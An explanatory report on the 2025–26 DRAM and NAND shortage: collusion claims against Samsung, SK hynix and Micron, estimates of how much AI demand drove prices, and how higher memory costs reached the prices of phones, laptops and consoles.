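Critics of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron blame much of the shortage on "supply discipline", the memory industry's term, used by IDC, for making no more chips than customers will buy at a good price. They argue that the three firms cut output in the slump of 2022–23, invested too cautiously when demand returned, and now earn exceptional margins on chips they helped to make scarce. Consumers who sued the companies in June 2026 complain of a market "crippled by the behavior of DRAM oligopolists", as Hunt (2026) reported in *"DRAM oligopolists" are working together to inflate prices and choke supply*.

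These critics can accept that AI demand set off the price rise, but they object to how the suppliers responded. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring to inflate RAM* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that in a truly competitive market, at least one maker would have raised output to win sales and the others would have had to react.

### The cuts of 2022–23

SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022. Samsung had often kept its factories running through slumps to win market share. It did not announce a cut until 7 April 2023, the day it estimated that its quarterly profit had fallen by about 96%.

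A company that cuts output alone takes a risk, because an idle factory saves little money and rivals that keep producing benefit from the higher price. SK hynix and Micron cut output for more than four months without the largest maker joining them. That looks more like companies reacting to heavy losses than like a planned campaign, although a cartel can have a reluctant member.

The cuts in investment, above all the long delay to Samsung's P5 line, matter more than the cuts in production. The idle DRAM lines were running again well before prices jumped in autumn 2025, so the production cuts can't explain the shortage directly.

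### How three firms can hold back without an agreement

Suppose three equal firms each sell 100 units of memory at $10, and a unit costs $4 to make, so each firm earns $600. If one of them made 10% more, total supply would rise by 3.3%. How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each 1% change in price. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price has to drop by about 6.7%, to $9.33, for buyers to take the extra memory. The firm would then sell 110 units but earn only $587, so it has a reason not to expand even if its rivals keep their output unchanged.

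A firm that sells only 10 units would raise its profit from $60 to about $65 by making one more, because a single unit barely lowers the price. Thirty small firms would therefore keep expanding where three large ones would stop.

When buyers respond more strongly to price, a firm's decision to limit output depends on what its rivals do. With an elasticity of 1, a firm that expands alone sees the price fall to $9.67 and earns $623. If the other two then expand by as much, the price drops to $9 and each firm earns $550. A firm that expects its rivals to follow will probably not expand, because it would gain $23 briefly and then lose $50 lastingly. Economists call this tacit collusion, even if the firms never communicate.

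Memory makers can predict one another's moves fairly well. All three tell investors how much they plan to spend and when new factories should open, and research firms track their output and prices. Rivals can see a factory going up years before its chips go on sale, so they have time to match it. Even so, the makers often fail to hold back supply. The industry expanded into the slumps of 2019 and 2023, when all three would have been better off building less.

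### The cartel of 1998–2002

Holding back in this way is lawful in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, covers agreements between competitors. When firms watch one another and independently make similar choices, courts call it "conscious parallelism", which is legal even if customers pay more. To prove a cartel, a prosecutor or plaintiff needs evidence of an agreement, such as emails, meeting notes or a participant's testimony. Where there is no direct evidence, courts look for "plus factors", facts that suggest the firms agreed, such as a costly decision that makes sense only if rivals do the same.

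Memory makers have run a cartel before. From July 1998 to June 2002, sales staff at competing companies discussed what to charge large computer makers, agreed on prices and exchanged sales figures to check that everyone complied. The US Justice Department began investigating in 2002 after Dell and Gateway complained about DRAM prices, and four companies pleaded guilty.

| Company | US fine |
|---|---|
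| Samsung | $300 million |
| Hynix (now SK hynix) | $185 million |
| Infineon (Germany) | $160 million |
| Elpida (Japan) | $84 million |

Sun Woo Lee, a senior manager at Samsung, received an eight-month prison sentence and later became president of Samsung Europe. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine manufacturers a total of €331 million over the cartel. Micron also took part but was not fined in the United States or Europe because it cooperated with the authorities. TechSpot wrongly lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty. One of Micron's regional sales managers pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by withholding and altering documents.

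The industry had more large sellers at the time of the old cartel. Later slumps bankrupted Qimonda, Infineon's former memory business, and Elpida, which Micron bought. The three remaining suppliers can follow one another's moves with much less communication than the cartel needed. They therefore have less reason to form a new one, and investigators would find any collusion harder to prove.

### The failed suits over 2016–18

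DRAM prices nearly tripled between June 2016 and January 2018. In April 2018 buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in California, alleging that the three had coordinated to limit supply. A federal judge dismissed the claims in September 2019 and an amended version in November 2020, according to Simpson Thacher (2022), the law firm that represented Micron.

According to a ruling in the case published by FindLaw, the buyers adequately alleged that the companies reduced supply at the same time, but not the "plus factors", the additional facts that would point to an agreement. Their first complaint also failed to connect the alleged scheme to the prices they paid for their devices.

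The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in March 2022. It accepted that the companies' earlier crimes gave some support to the buyers' theory, but found that the allegations as a whole did not suggest "anything more than conscious parallelism", as quoted in Morrison & Foerster's *This Week at the Ninth*. The court declined to revive the case that May, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) by O'Melveny, the law firm that represented Samsung. O'Melveny's *Making History* reports that companies that had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal. The suits ended before trial, so no court decided whether the three had colluded.

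### The lawsuit of 2026

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states filed a suit on 25 June 2026. They allege that the three companies have conspired to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM since late 2022, and that its price rose by 697% in 18 months. The companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of an earlier one that had failed, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. Judge Noël Wise disagreed and let the suit go ahead on 14 November. She likened the companies to "hawks flying in formation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Micron, Samsung*.

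At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they plausibly suggest an agreement, so the ruling is not a finding that the suppliers colluded. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) describes how Wise treated each part of the complaint.

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view |
|---|---|
| All three cut supply in 2022–23 | Parallel conduct, despite Samsung's delay |
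| All three moved capacity to HBM | Parallel, but not enough alone, because HBM was more profitable |
| They locked in HBM contracts and did not expand conventional DRAM despite record prices | Suggests an agreement, together with Micron's closure of Crucial |
| Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM factories | Suggests an agreement |
| All three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making mainstream DDR4 | Suggests an agreement |
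| All three adopted near-identical questions for customers in January 2026 | Strongly suggests an agreement |
| They wound down DDR3, an older type | Not parallel, because Micron kept making it |
| They signalled plans in public statements to investors | No stronger than in the failed suit |
| They met at industry conferences | Not relied on |

The most striking new evidence is that the companies allegedly asked buyers how they planned to use the DRAM they were ordering. Sellers have an ordinary reason to ask this in a shortage, because some customers order more than they need. Wise doubted that AI demand explained the questions, because the AI boom was already years old. But conventional DRAM had become scarce only a few months earlier, so the timing fits an innocent explanation better than she allowed. The similar wording of the companies' questions is harder to explain, although one company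 could have copied a form that a customer showed it.

Self-interest could explain several of the other moves. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused long-term agreements with major buyers of conventional DRAM, but a seller that expects prices to rise has good reason not to lock in current ones. By closing Crucial, Micron could sell the same chips to data centres.

The exit from DDR4 is more suspicious, because all three companies decided on it between April and June 2025, while many customers still needed the chips. The companies say they feared Chinese competition. Wise set that explanation aside because it was not in the complaint, but the companies can present evidence for it later.

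The companies have until 7 December to answer the complaint, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs bought from shops and device brands rather than from the chipmakers. Such indirect purchasers generally cannot recover damages under federal law, so they are also suing under the laws of five states. Both sides agree that the state claims depend on the federal one. Any compensation is probably years away, and it would not increase the supply of memory.

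### Restraint or caution

The companies attribute their conduct to booming AI demand, and their recent losses also gave them reason to build slowly. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won ($11 billion) and SK hynix lost about 7.7 trillion won ($6 billion). Micron's loss was similar to SK hynix's. Those losses, and the earlier failures of Elpida and Qimonda, were enough to make managers wary of new factories without any conspiracy.

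The strength of demand also surprised people outside the memory industry. IDC published a pessimistic scenario for phone sales in December 2025, and it was out of date by February.

The makers' factories are now running full, which is good evidence against the charge that they are withholding chips today. It does not rule out the charge that they built too little capacity in 2023 and 2024, since a company can also hold back supply by not adding production lines.

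Investment since then is hard to interpret. Over the past year DRAM revenue has grown far faster than spending on equipment for memory factories. With more sellers, that growth might have drawn more investment. But makers can't install machines in unfinished buildings, and all three are planning large expansions. If they postpone those plans while prices and demand stay high, caution will become a less convincing explanation for the slower growth in spending.

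Smaller makers are a possible comparison, because they lose less when their expansion lowers prices. If they add capacity much faster than the big three at the same prices, the big three are probably holding back. China's CXMT is the obvious candidate, but state support and US trade controls also affect its decisions.

So far the public evidence fits three cautious companies with a great deal of market power at least as well as it fits a cartel. The most useful evidence would be the investment plans their managers considered in 2023 and 2024. Managers may have rejected a factory out of caution, because demand looked weak, or to keep extra chips from lowering the price of their existing output, which is lawful if the company decided alone. A rival's promise not to build either would be evidence of a cartel. The lawsuit could uncover these records, as could the Federal Trade Commission study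 that the Abundance Institute has proposed, since the commission can order companies to hand over internal information.

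## How much of the memory price rise AI demand caused

Supporters of all three accounts can accept that AI demand set off the rise in memory prices. It is harder to say how much of the rise AI demand caused, because other things changed at the same time and the size of the rise depends on the product and the starting month.

### How far prices have risen

The contract price of a standard DDR5 chip has risen more than fivefold in about a year, and that of a DDR4 chip almost fourfold. TechRadar gives both DDR5 contract prices and the latest DDR4 contract price. The October 2025 DDR4 price comes from Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025). Two articles in The Asia Business Daily give the other earlier prices, *DRAM 'Panic Buying'... Samsung Also Postpones Price Negotiations* for DDR5 spot and *November DRAM and NAND Prices Fall Most Sharply This Year* for NAND.

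| Chip and type of price | Earlier price | Recent price | Recent ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, 16-gigabit, contract | $8.70 (October 2025) | $48 (September 2026) | 5.5 |
| DDR5, 16-gigabit, spot | $16.13 (4 November 2025) | $60.33 (27 November 2026) | 3.7 |
| DDR4, 8-gigabit, contract | $7.00 (October 2025) | $27.50 (October 2026) | 3.9 |
| NAND, 128-gigabit, contract | $2.16 (November 2024) | $28.20 (November 2026) | 13 |

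Spot prices rose first. TrendForce (2025) reported that the DDR5 spot price rose 307% from the start of September to 19 November 2025, so a comparison that starts in early November misses much of the first jump. The NAND figure exaggerates the rise for storage in general because it starts in a month when the price had just dropped by 30% and tracks the price of only one older type of chip, which had become especially scarce.

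Cloud companies mostly buy server memory. TrendForce reported that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and projected a further 270% rise in 2026. If the projection holds, server DRAM will cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as it did in mid-2025.

Shop prices have followed. In August 2026, 128 gigabytes of DDR5 was on sale for $3,399 (Tom's Hardware, *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*). A kit of that size reached 550,000 yen in Akihabara in early November (佐藤, 2026, *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に*). The average US price of a 32-gigabyte kit was about $675 in late November (Pritchard, 2026, *RAM Prices in 2027*). The 16 chips in such a kit would cost $768 at September's contract price, so sellers are probably still using chips they bought earlier, or cheaper Chinese ones.

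Official figures from South Korea also show the rise. In May 2026 alone, export prices rose 7.6% for DRAM and 19.5% for flash memory, according to SBS Star's *Semiconductor Demand Drives Export Prices Up for 11th Consecutive Month* (2026). The Korea Times' *Import prices fall again in October on stronger Korean won* (2026) reported that the price index for all Korean exports then fell in August and September. The index rose 0.7% in October, led by electronics, especially memory for AI data centres, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's import prices turn lower in October on cheaper oil* (2026).

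Revenue gives a broader measure of price, because makers are shipping only slightly more memory than a year ago. The table combines TrendForce's revenue totals from its own *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) and from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and report on the third quarter. The figure for early 2026 is calculated from the next quarter's growth rate.

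| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | about $97 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

According to Counterpoint, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). TrendForce's totals imply nearly the same growth in revenue. The average price, $1.90 a gigabit, was almost double the roughly $1 a gigabit that server memory cost in 2018, at the peak of the last boom. HBM revenue only doubled, so the price of conventional DRAM probably rose to more than 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

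### How much demand must have grown

When buyers barely respond to price, a modest increase in demand can multiply the price, so demand did not have to grow 4.5 times to raise it that much.

Suppose the price elasticity of demand is −0.2, so that a 1% higher price reduces purchases by about 0.2%. A price 4.5 times as high would then cut purchases to 0.74 of their old level. Makers sold 1.04 times as much as a year earlier, so at the old price buyers would have wanted 1.04 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.4 times as much. If buyers respond more strongly to price, demand must have grown by more than this.

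The same method shows what the price would have been if supply had grown faster. The last column below assumes supply growth of 20%, roughly what Micron expected for the industry in 2026.

| Price elasticity of demand | Growth in demand at the old price | Rise in price, actual | Rise in price if shipments had grown 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | about 40% | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| −0.5 | about 120% | 4.5 times | 3.4 times |
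| −1 | about 370% | 4.5 times | 3.9 times |

The elasticities are assumed rather than measured. The method also assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price, that everyone pays the average price, and that buyers get all the memory they want at that price. Buyers have not been able to get all they want, as Micron's customers in Japan found, so demand may have grown by more than the table's estimates.

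The calculation covers all demand, not only AI's, but sales to different customers help to separate AI demand from the rest. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20% over the year, according to TechRadar. Phone and PC makers bought less memory because it cost more, as buyers do when someone else's demand has pushed up the price. Data centres bought more despite the higher price, so their own demand must have grown.

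In November 2025, as the surge began, TrendForce wrote that cloud companies were relatively flexible about cost, so other buyers had to raise their offers to secure supply. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) adds that suppliers put server customers first and gave PC makers the same amount as before or less. In the third quarter of 2026, North American cloud companies signed long-term agreements and then ordered even more server memory. Evertiq reports that TrendForce considers those extra orders the main reason contract prices rose.

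Not all of this memory goes into AI systems. Cloud companies also run websites, databases and office software, and they replace old servers regardless of AI demand. TrendForce attributes much of their buying of ordinary servers to AI, because AI agents need conventional processors and memory to run programs and search for information. This is a plausible interpretation of the orders, but a company may describe a routine replacement as an AI investment.

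### AI's share of memory

Published estimates of AI's share run from about 20% to 70%, mainly because they measure different things. Ke cites a projection that AI will use about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. The CSIS report's estimate of 50–70% covers all data centres and measures memory chips rather than wafers. TrendForce's figure of 47%, which it forecasts will reach 68% in 2027, is a share of cloud companies' capital spending rather than memory makers' sales.

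The share also depends on whether it is measured in wafers, bits or revenue. If 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers go to HBM, and an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits as any other, HBM makes up 20% of the wafers but 8% of the bits. If each HBM bit also sells for twice as much as a conventional one, HBM brings in 14% of the revenue. None of these figures includes the DDR5 in AI servers, which can add far more bits than the HBM does.

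HBM's share of DRAM revenue is a misleading measure of AI's influence. The share has fallen by more than half in a year, which makes that influence appear to be shrinking, but cloud companies greatly increased their purchases of conventional DRAM at the same time.

A group of buyers can have a large effect on the price even with a small share of the market. If supply is fixed and one group adds demand equal to 10% of the market, the price rises by about 60% when the price elasticity of demand is −0.2 and by 21% when it is −0.5. AI's share of the growth in demand therefore matters more than its share of all the memory sold.

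### The claim that OpenAI takes 40% of the world's DRAM

The best-known figure for AI's share of memory output is 40%, and it covers only OpenAI. The company's letters of intent of October 2025 were for up to 900,000 wafers a month, which would be 40% of a world output of about 2.25 million. But 900,000 is a maximum, and a letter of intent usually sets out what companies hope to agree later.

Later accounts sometimes treat the figure as the amount purchased. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, calls OpenAI's Stargate project "the largest concentration of memory purchased at or near peak prices" and cites reports of up to 40% of global output. If all AI companies together use about 20% of DRAM wafers in 2026, OpenAI can't be taking 40%.

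OpenAI has not announced orders anywhere near that size. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin in the autumn of 2026, but by 11 November neither company had reported a memory supply deal, according to TechRadar. Shortly before the meeting, Altman called it "quite terrible" that so much scarce DRAM sits in personal computers. He later said people had taken the remark out of context. OpenAI may still use a lot of memory without its own supply contract, because it rents servers from cloud companies and uses processors that come with HBM attached.

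The letters may have raised prices without any chips being delivered, by making other customers afraid of running out. By early November 2025, companies were buying as if it were "buy now or never" and the DDR5 spot price was rising by about $1 a day, according to The Asia Business Daily. But cloud companies were also increasing their orders that month, and TrendForce raised its forecast for the quarter's price increase from 8–13% to 18–23% because of those orders (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). The letters and the orders came so close together that price data can't separate their effects.

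### Other causes of the rise

The retirement of DDR4 is the best-supported rival cause, at least for DDR4. The contract price of the standard chip rose from $1.35 in November 2024 to $6.30 in September 2025, before OpenAI signed its letters and before the wider shortage reached shoppers. Financial News dates the sharp rise in spot prices to mid-May 2025, when the big makers were deciding to stop production. But over the following year the price of DDR5 rose more than that of DDR4, even though makers were expanding DDR5 production. Customers switching from DDR4 added some demand for DDR5, but cloud companies added much more. AI also partly caused the retirement, because it gave makers a more profitable use for the wafers.

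Stockpiling probably made the rise steeper. Companies that run servers were "aggressively accumulating inventory" in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026), and Evertiq reported in October that PC makers were buying ahead because they expected tight supply in 2027. If every buyer bought an extra week's worth of memory in a 13-week quarter, demand would rise by about 8%. That would raise the price by 16% at an elasticity of −0.5, or 45% at −0.2. The effect lasts only while stocks keep growing, and it reverses when buyers use them up. A year is a long time for stockpiling alone to keep prices rising. Many of the stockpilers are AI companies or firms worried about competing with them.

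US export controls restrict the equipment that Chinese memory makers can buy, which limits how much supply they can add. With the elasticities used above, 5% more DRAM in the world would lower the price by 9–22%. The controls began well before the price jump, so they can't explain its timing, but they made prices more sensitive to new demand. The same is true of memory makers' cuts in investment after the last slump.

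DRAM's cost per bit has been flat for more than a decade because engineers struggle to shrink the capacitor that holds each bit, according to *The Kernel's Write* (Shim, Mohr and Levis, 2026). In earlier booms, falling costs helped offset rising prices, but they now do little to offset them. Flat costs alone can't cause a price to quadruple, however.

Tariffs are a weak explanation for the price rise. A US import duty raises what American buyers pay, but it isn't part of the contract price that Korean makers charge, and prices have risen sharply in Japan too. Fear of tariffs may have led some importers to buy early in 2025.

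The Windows 11 upgrade cycle is also a poor explanation for the price rise. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many people and companies replaced old computers around that time. If those purchases were still driving prices, PC sales would be strong. But TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall 9% in the last quarter of 2026, after a 14% drop in the third, while PC DRAM prices rose 13–18%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026).

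The Iran conflict raised energy costs in 2026, after memory had already become scarce. The oil surge helped raise Korean prices for chemicals and industrial gas, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Producer Prices Rise for Ninth Consecutive Month* (2026). Chipmakers use both, but production costs are now a small part of memory prices. Micron forecasts a gross margin of 81%, which leaves 19% of revenue for production costs. Even if the conflict had raised all of those costs by a fifth, the increase would account for only about 3% of the price. In October, Korean memory export prices rose even though oil prices fell.

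### What happened when the outlook for AI changed

If AI demand drives memory prices, those prices should fall when buyers expect AI to need less memory. One such moment came on 24 March 2026, when researchers publicised TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data a language model stores about the text it is processing. They reported that it cut memory use sixfold in their tests. Shares in memory makers fell, and shops charged somewhat less for memory kits in the following months.

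The dip supports only a loose link between AI and prices, because shoppers were already resisting high prices and kits might have become cheaper anyway. Contract prices, which respond more to what companies need, kept rising, with server DDR5 up 53–58% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce. TurboQuant compresses only the temporary data a model stores while running, not the model itself, and it may encourage people to use AI more by making it cheaper to run. Matsuoka argues that this kind of compression is already near its theoretical limit, so engineers can't keep repeating the saving.

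Prices for different kinds of memory then began to diverge. In July 2026, second-hand 16-gigabyte DDR4 modules in Shenzhen's electronics market were more than 30% below their peak (Read, 2026, in *Trendforce*). That same week, Han (2026), in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*, reported that AI and server customers were absorbing the available DDR5. If AI demand caused the shortage, prices should weaken for ordinary computer memory before they weaken for memory that servers can use, as happened here.

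The softer DRAM spot prices of November 2026 are harder to interpret, because AI companies buy mostly under contract rather than on the spot market. Contract prices are rising more slowly too, but the price ceilings in long-term agreements would slow them regardless of demand. Suppliers may also be holding back chips. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts could be right if larger customers get chips that would have gone to smaller ones. That would support critics of both the suppliers and the AI buyers.

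NAND is a better test because its AI customers have recently changed their orders. At the start of October, TrendForce expected NAND contract prices to rise 15–20% in the quarter, led by SSDs for AI data centres. By 25 November, after Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders, it was forecasting oversupply, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). AI demand probably caused much of the earlier price rise, since the market weakened when AI orders did, although competition from YMTC also contributed to the weakening.

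### How much to attribute to AI

The price of DRAM rose by about 350% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. One way to estimate AI's contribution is to calculate how much the price would have risen without it. If ordinary demand, from phones, PCs and non-AI servers, would have grown 10% and shipments had still grown 4%, the price would have risen by 12% at a price elasticity of demand of −0.5 and by 32% at −0.2. If ordinary demand had grown 20%, which is a lot for a year of weak device sales, the price would have risen by 33% or 105% respectively.

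On these assumptions, AI demand accounts for at least 70% of the rise. The share could be higher, because without AI, memory makers would have used fewer wafers for HBM and made more DDR5. It could be lower if cloud companies have labelled a lot of ordinary server buying as AI, or if the price elasticity of demand is even closer to zero than −0.2. The estimate also includes the stockpiling that AI demand set off. There is good evidence that AI caused most of the rise, but the 70% figure is rough.

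Slow supply growth also caused a large share of the price rise. If shipments had grown 20%, the same surge in demand would have raised the price to 2.2 times its old level at an elasticity of −0.2, or 3.4 times at −0.5, instead of 4.5 times. This is consistent with the estimate for AI. The rise depended on both a surge in demand and a supply that could not keep up, and their effects multiply, so the shares of the rise that would disappear without each cause can add up to more than 100%.

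The case that AI demand raised prices is strongest for server memory and DDR5. For DDR4, it is good for the past year but weak for the rise before September 2025, which was probably due mainly to the end of DDR4 production. AI data centres account for much of the demand for NAND, but that market's recent turn shows how quickly prices can change when a few large customers order less.

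## How far chip prices reach phones, laptops and consoles

DRAM cost about 4.5 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. IDC expects the average phone to cost 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. The increase for phones is much smaller because memory is only one of many parts in a device, and the parts account for only some of what a shopper pays. Manufacturers also decide how much of the extra cost to add to their prices. Pass-through is economists' term for the share of a cost increase that reaches the shopper's price.

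### How manufacturers respond to dearer memory

When memory costs more, a manufacturer can raise the price of a device, accept a thinner margin, fit less memory or drop the model. Large companies often do several of these at once. HP told investors in February 2026 that memory prices had doubled in a quarter. It was signing long-term agreements, approving new suppliers, reconfiguring its computers and raising some prices, according to CRN's *HP CFO*. Its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, expected to recover the whole cost "over time", so HP would have to absorb some of it in the meantime. HP had also raised computer prices during an earlier memory chip shortage (Fortune, 2017).

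Apple's high margins allowed it to absorb the extra cost for longer, until late June 2026. Even makers that raise prices may not recover the full extra cost. In July, Counterpoint Research expected margins on new flagship phones to stay slightly below those of the 2025 models despite higher retail prices (*Reshuffling the BoM*, 2026).

Makers can raise the real price of a device without changing its price tag by fitting less memory. iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* cites IDC's example of a phone that had 12 gigabytes of working memory and 256 gigabytes of storage a year ago and now has 8 and 128 at the same price. At the third quarter's average DRAM price, leaving out 4 gigabytes of working memory saves the maker about $61, not counting the savings on storage. Makers can also save on other parts to pay for the memory. Counterpoint found fewer high-end processors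 and cameras in mid-range phones.

Some makers have stopped selling their cheapest models. Transsion, the Chinese company behind the Tecno, Infinix and itel brands, built its business on budget phones. Memory costs turned those phones into a "margin liability", according to TechInsights (2026), and the company is moving from phones under $100 to phones at $100–199. IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that worldwide shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that fall is due to price rises, because a phone that goes from $95 to $110 leaves the category.

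### From the cost of parts to the price of a PC

HP's figures can be used to estimate how much the cost of a PC's parts has risen. Late in 2025, the company said memory and storage made up 15–18% of its bill of materials, the total cost of a device's parts. In February 2026, it put the share at about 35% for its financial year. Engadget's *HP says RAM now accounts for more than a third* attributes the whole 35% to working memory, but the Parkhill quote in the article covers storage too.

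The cost of memory and storage rose by more than their share of the bill did, because the total bill also grew. In a $100 bill for parts, memory and storage would cost $16.50, using the middle of HP's range, and everything else would cost $83.50. If everything else still costs $83.50 but now makes up 65% of the bill, the new total is $83.50 ÷ 0.65, or about $128.50. Memory and storage then cost about $45, 2.7 times as much as before, and the whole bill has risen by 28%. The bill rises by 31% if memory and storage started at 15% of it, and by 26% if they started at 18%.

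The effect of chip prices on the retail price depends on how the maker and the shop set their margins. Suppose a laptop contains $500 of parts and sells for $800. The other $300 covers assembly, shipping, software, marketing, the shop's costs and everyone's profit.

| | Before | Only the extra dollars passed on | Percentage margins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $500 | $642 | $642 |
| Everything else, including profit | $300 | $300 | $386 |
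| Retail price | $800 | $942 | $1,028 |
| Rise in price | | 18% | 28% |

If sellers raise the price by only the added cost, pass-through is 100% and they earn the same amount on each laptop. To keep the same percentage margin, they have to charge $228 more for a laptop that costs $142 more to make, a pass-through of 160%. Investors watch percentage margins, so managers have a reason to try to maintain them. Competitors limit how much they can raise prices, especially a competitor that bought its memory earlier or more cheaply.

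Memory has become more expensive since HP made its estimate in February. If the memory and storage in the same laptop now cost 4.5 times as much as before the shortage, its parts would cost $289 more, and passing on only that increase would raise the retail price by 36%. HP probably pays less than this calculation assumes, because it has supply agreements and can change what it puts in its computers.

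### Why shoppers notice late

Stocks of cheaper memory can delay a rise in device prices by months. If a maker has three months of memory in stock, uses the oldest first and needs six weeks to build a laptop and get it to a shop, a rise in chip prices today would affect the laptop's price in about four and a half months. The maker could charge more at once, since it will have to replace the chips at the new price, but a rival with just as much old stock could undercut it. Supply contracts with fixed or capped prices add to the delay.

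Launch dates matter most for phones, because makers often keep a model's list price unchanged until its successor arrives. They can then charge more for the new model without appearing to raise the price. When Apple raised the prices of other products in June 2026, it did not change iPhone prices. A month later, Counterpoint estimated that parts for the one-terabyte iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those for the 2025 version.

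A list of price rises can't include any cost the shortage added to a new product, because the product has no earlier price to compare. Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, announced its Steam Machine, a small gaming PC for the living room, in November 2025 without giving a price. In February 2026 it said that the shortage of memory and storage had forced it to reconsider the price and the shipping schedule.

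Old stock can also explain why bargains survive. In early December 2026, IDC noted that some holiday deals offered laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The eight DDR5 chips in a typical laptop like this would cost $384 at September's contract price. Sellers are unlikely to profit at $500 unless they paid much less for the memory, and IDC thinks this may be the last season for such offers.

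### Price changes for the same model

Comparing a model's price before and after a change is the best way to see pass-through, because the product stays the same. Apple's price changes of 25 June 2026 are among the clearest examples. The table uses US starting prices from Xinhua's *Apple raises prices of some Macs, iPads amid surging memory chip costs* (2026).

| Model | Old price | New price | Rise |
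|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Neo | $599 | $699 | 17% |
| MacBook Air, 13-inch, 512 GB | $1,099 | $1,299 | 18% |
| iPad Pro, 11-inch, 256 GB | $999 | $1,199 | 20% |
| iPad Air, 11-inch, 128 GB | $599 | $749 | 25% |

Apple said it had never seen component prices rise so much so quickly. Its own price increases don't closely match the amount of storage in each device. The iPad Air has the least storage of the three models whose capacity is listed, yet its price rose by the largest percentage. Apple changes prices in round amounts and sets them partly by what customers will pay, so the increases are only a loose guide to its costs.

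Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers for hobbyists and industry, is a better test because it sells the Raspberry Pi 5 with different amounts of memory on otherwise very similar boards. It raised prices in December 2025 and February 2026, both times because memory had become more expensive.

| Memory in the Raspberry Pi 5 | November 2025 | February 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
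| 2 GB | $50 | $65 | $15 (30%) |
| 4 GB | $60 | $85 | $25 (42%) |
| 8 GB | $80 | $125 | $45 (56%) |
| 16 GB | $120 | $205 | $85 (71%) |

Each extra gigabyte added exactly $5 to the price rise, and the company kept the 1-gigabyte version at $45. This is roughly what you would expect if it passed on the dollar cost of the memory and little else.

Memory kits have risen the most in price. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost around $100 in the summer of 2025 and now averages about $675 in the United States. The chips are nearly the whole product, so few other costs dilute the increase.

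Games console prices have moved less regularly. Sony cut the US price of the PlayStation 5 by $100 for Black Friday in November 2025, although memory prices were already rising. Those consoles contained memory that Sony had bought months earlier, and a console maker can accept a low margin on hardware because it also earns money from games and subscriptions. In April 2026 Sony raised the list price of the version with a disc drive by 18%, from $549.99 to $649.99. It blamed pressures in the global economy and did not single out memory.

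Some price rises during the shortage have other causes. Microsoft raised the US price of the Xbox Series X by $50, to $649.99, at the start of October 2025. Tariffs are a more likely cause than the shortage, because memory prices had only just begun to jump and the consoles already in warehouses contained older chips.

### Cheap phones are more exposed than expensive ones

Memory takes a larger share of the parts budget in a cheap phone. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan K, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that memory rose from 20% of a low-end phone's bill of materials in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% now. If the other parts still cost the same, memory costs 4.7 times as much and the whole bill has risen by 74%. In July, Counterpoint directly estimated a 70% rise over the year for similar low-end phones.

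| Type of phone | Memory's share of the bill | Rise in the bill, year to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end | 54% (latest estimate) | 70% |
| Mid-range | nearly 50% (latest estimate) | 52% |
| Premium | 41% (March forecast for Q2 2026) | nearly 50% |

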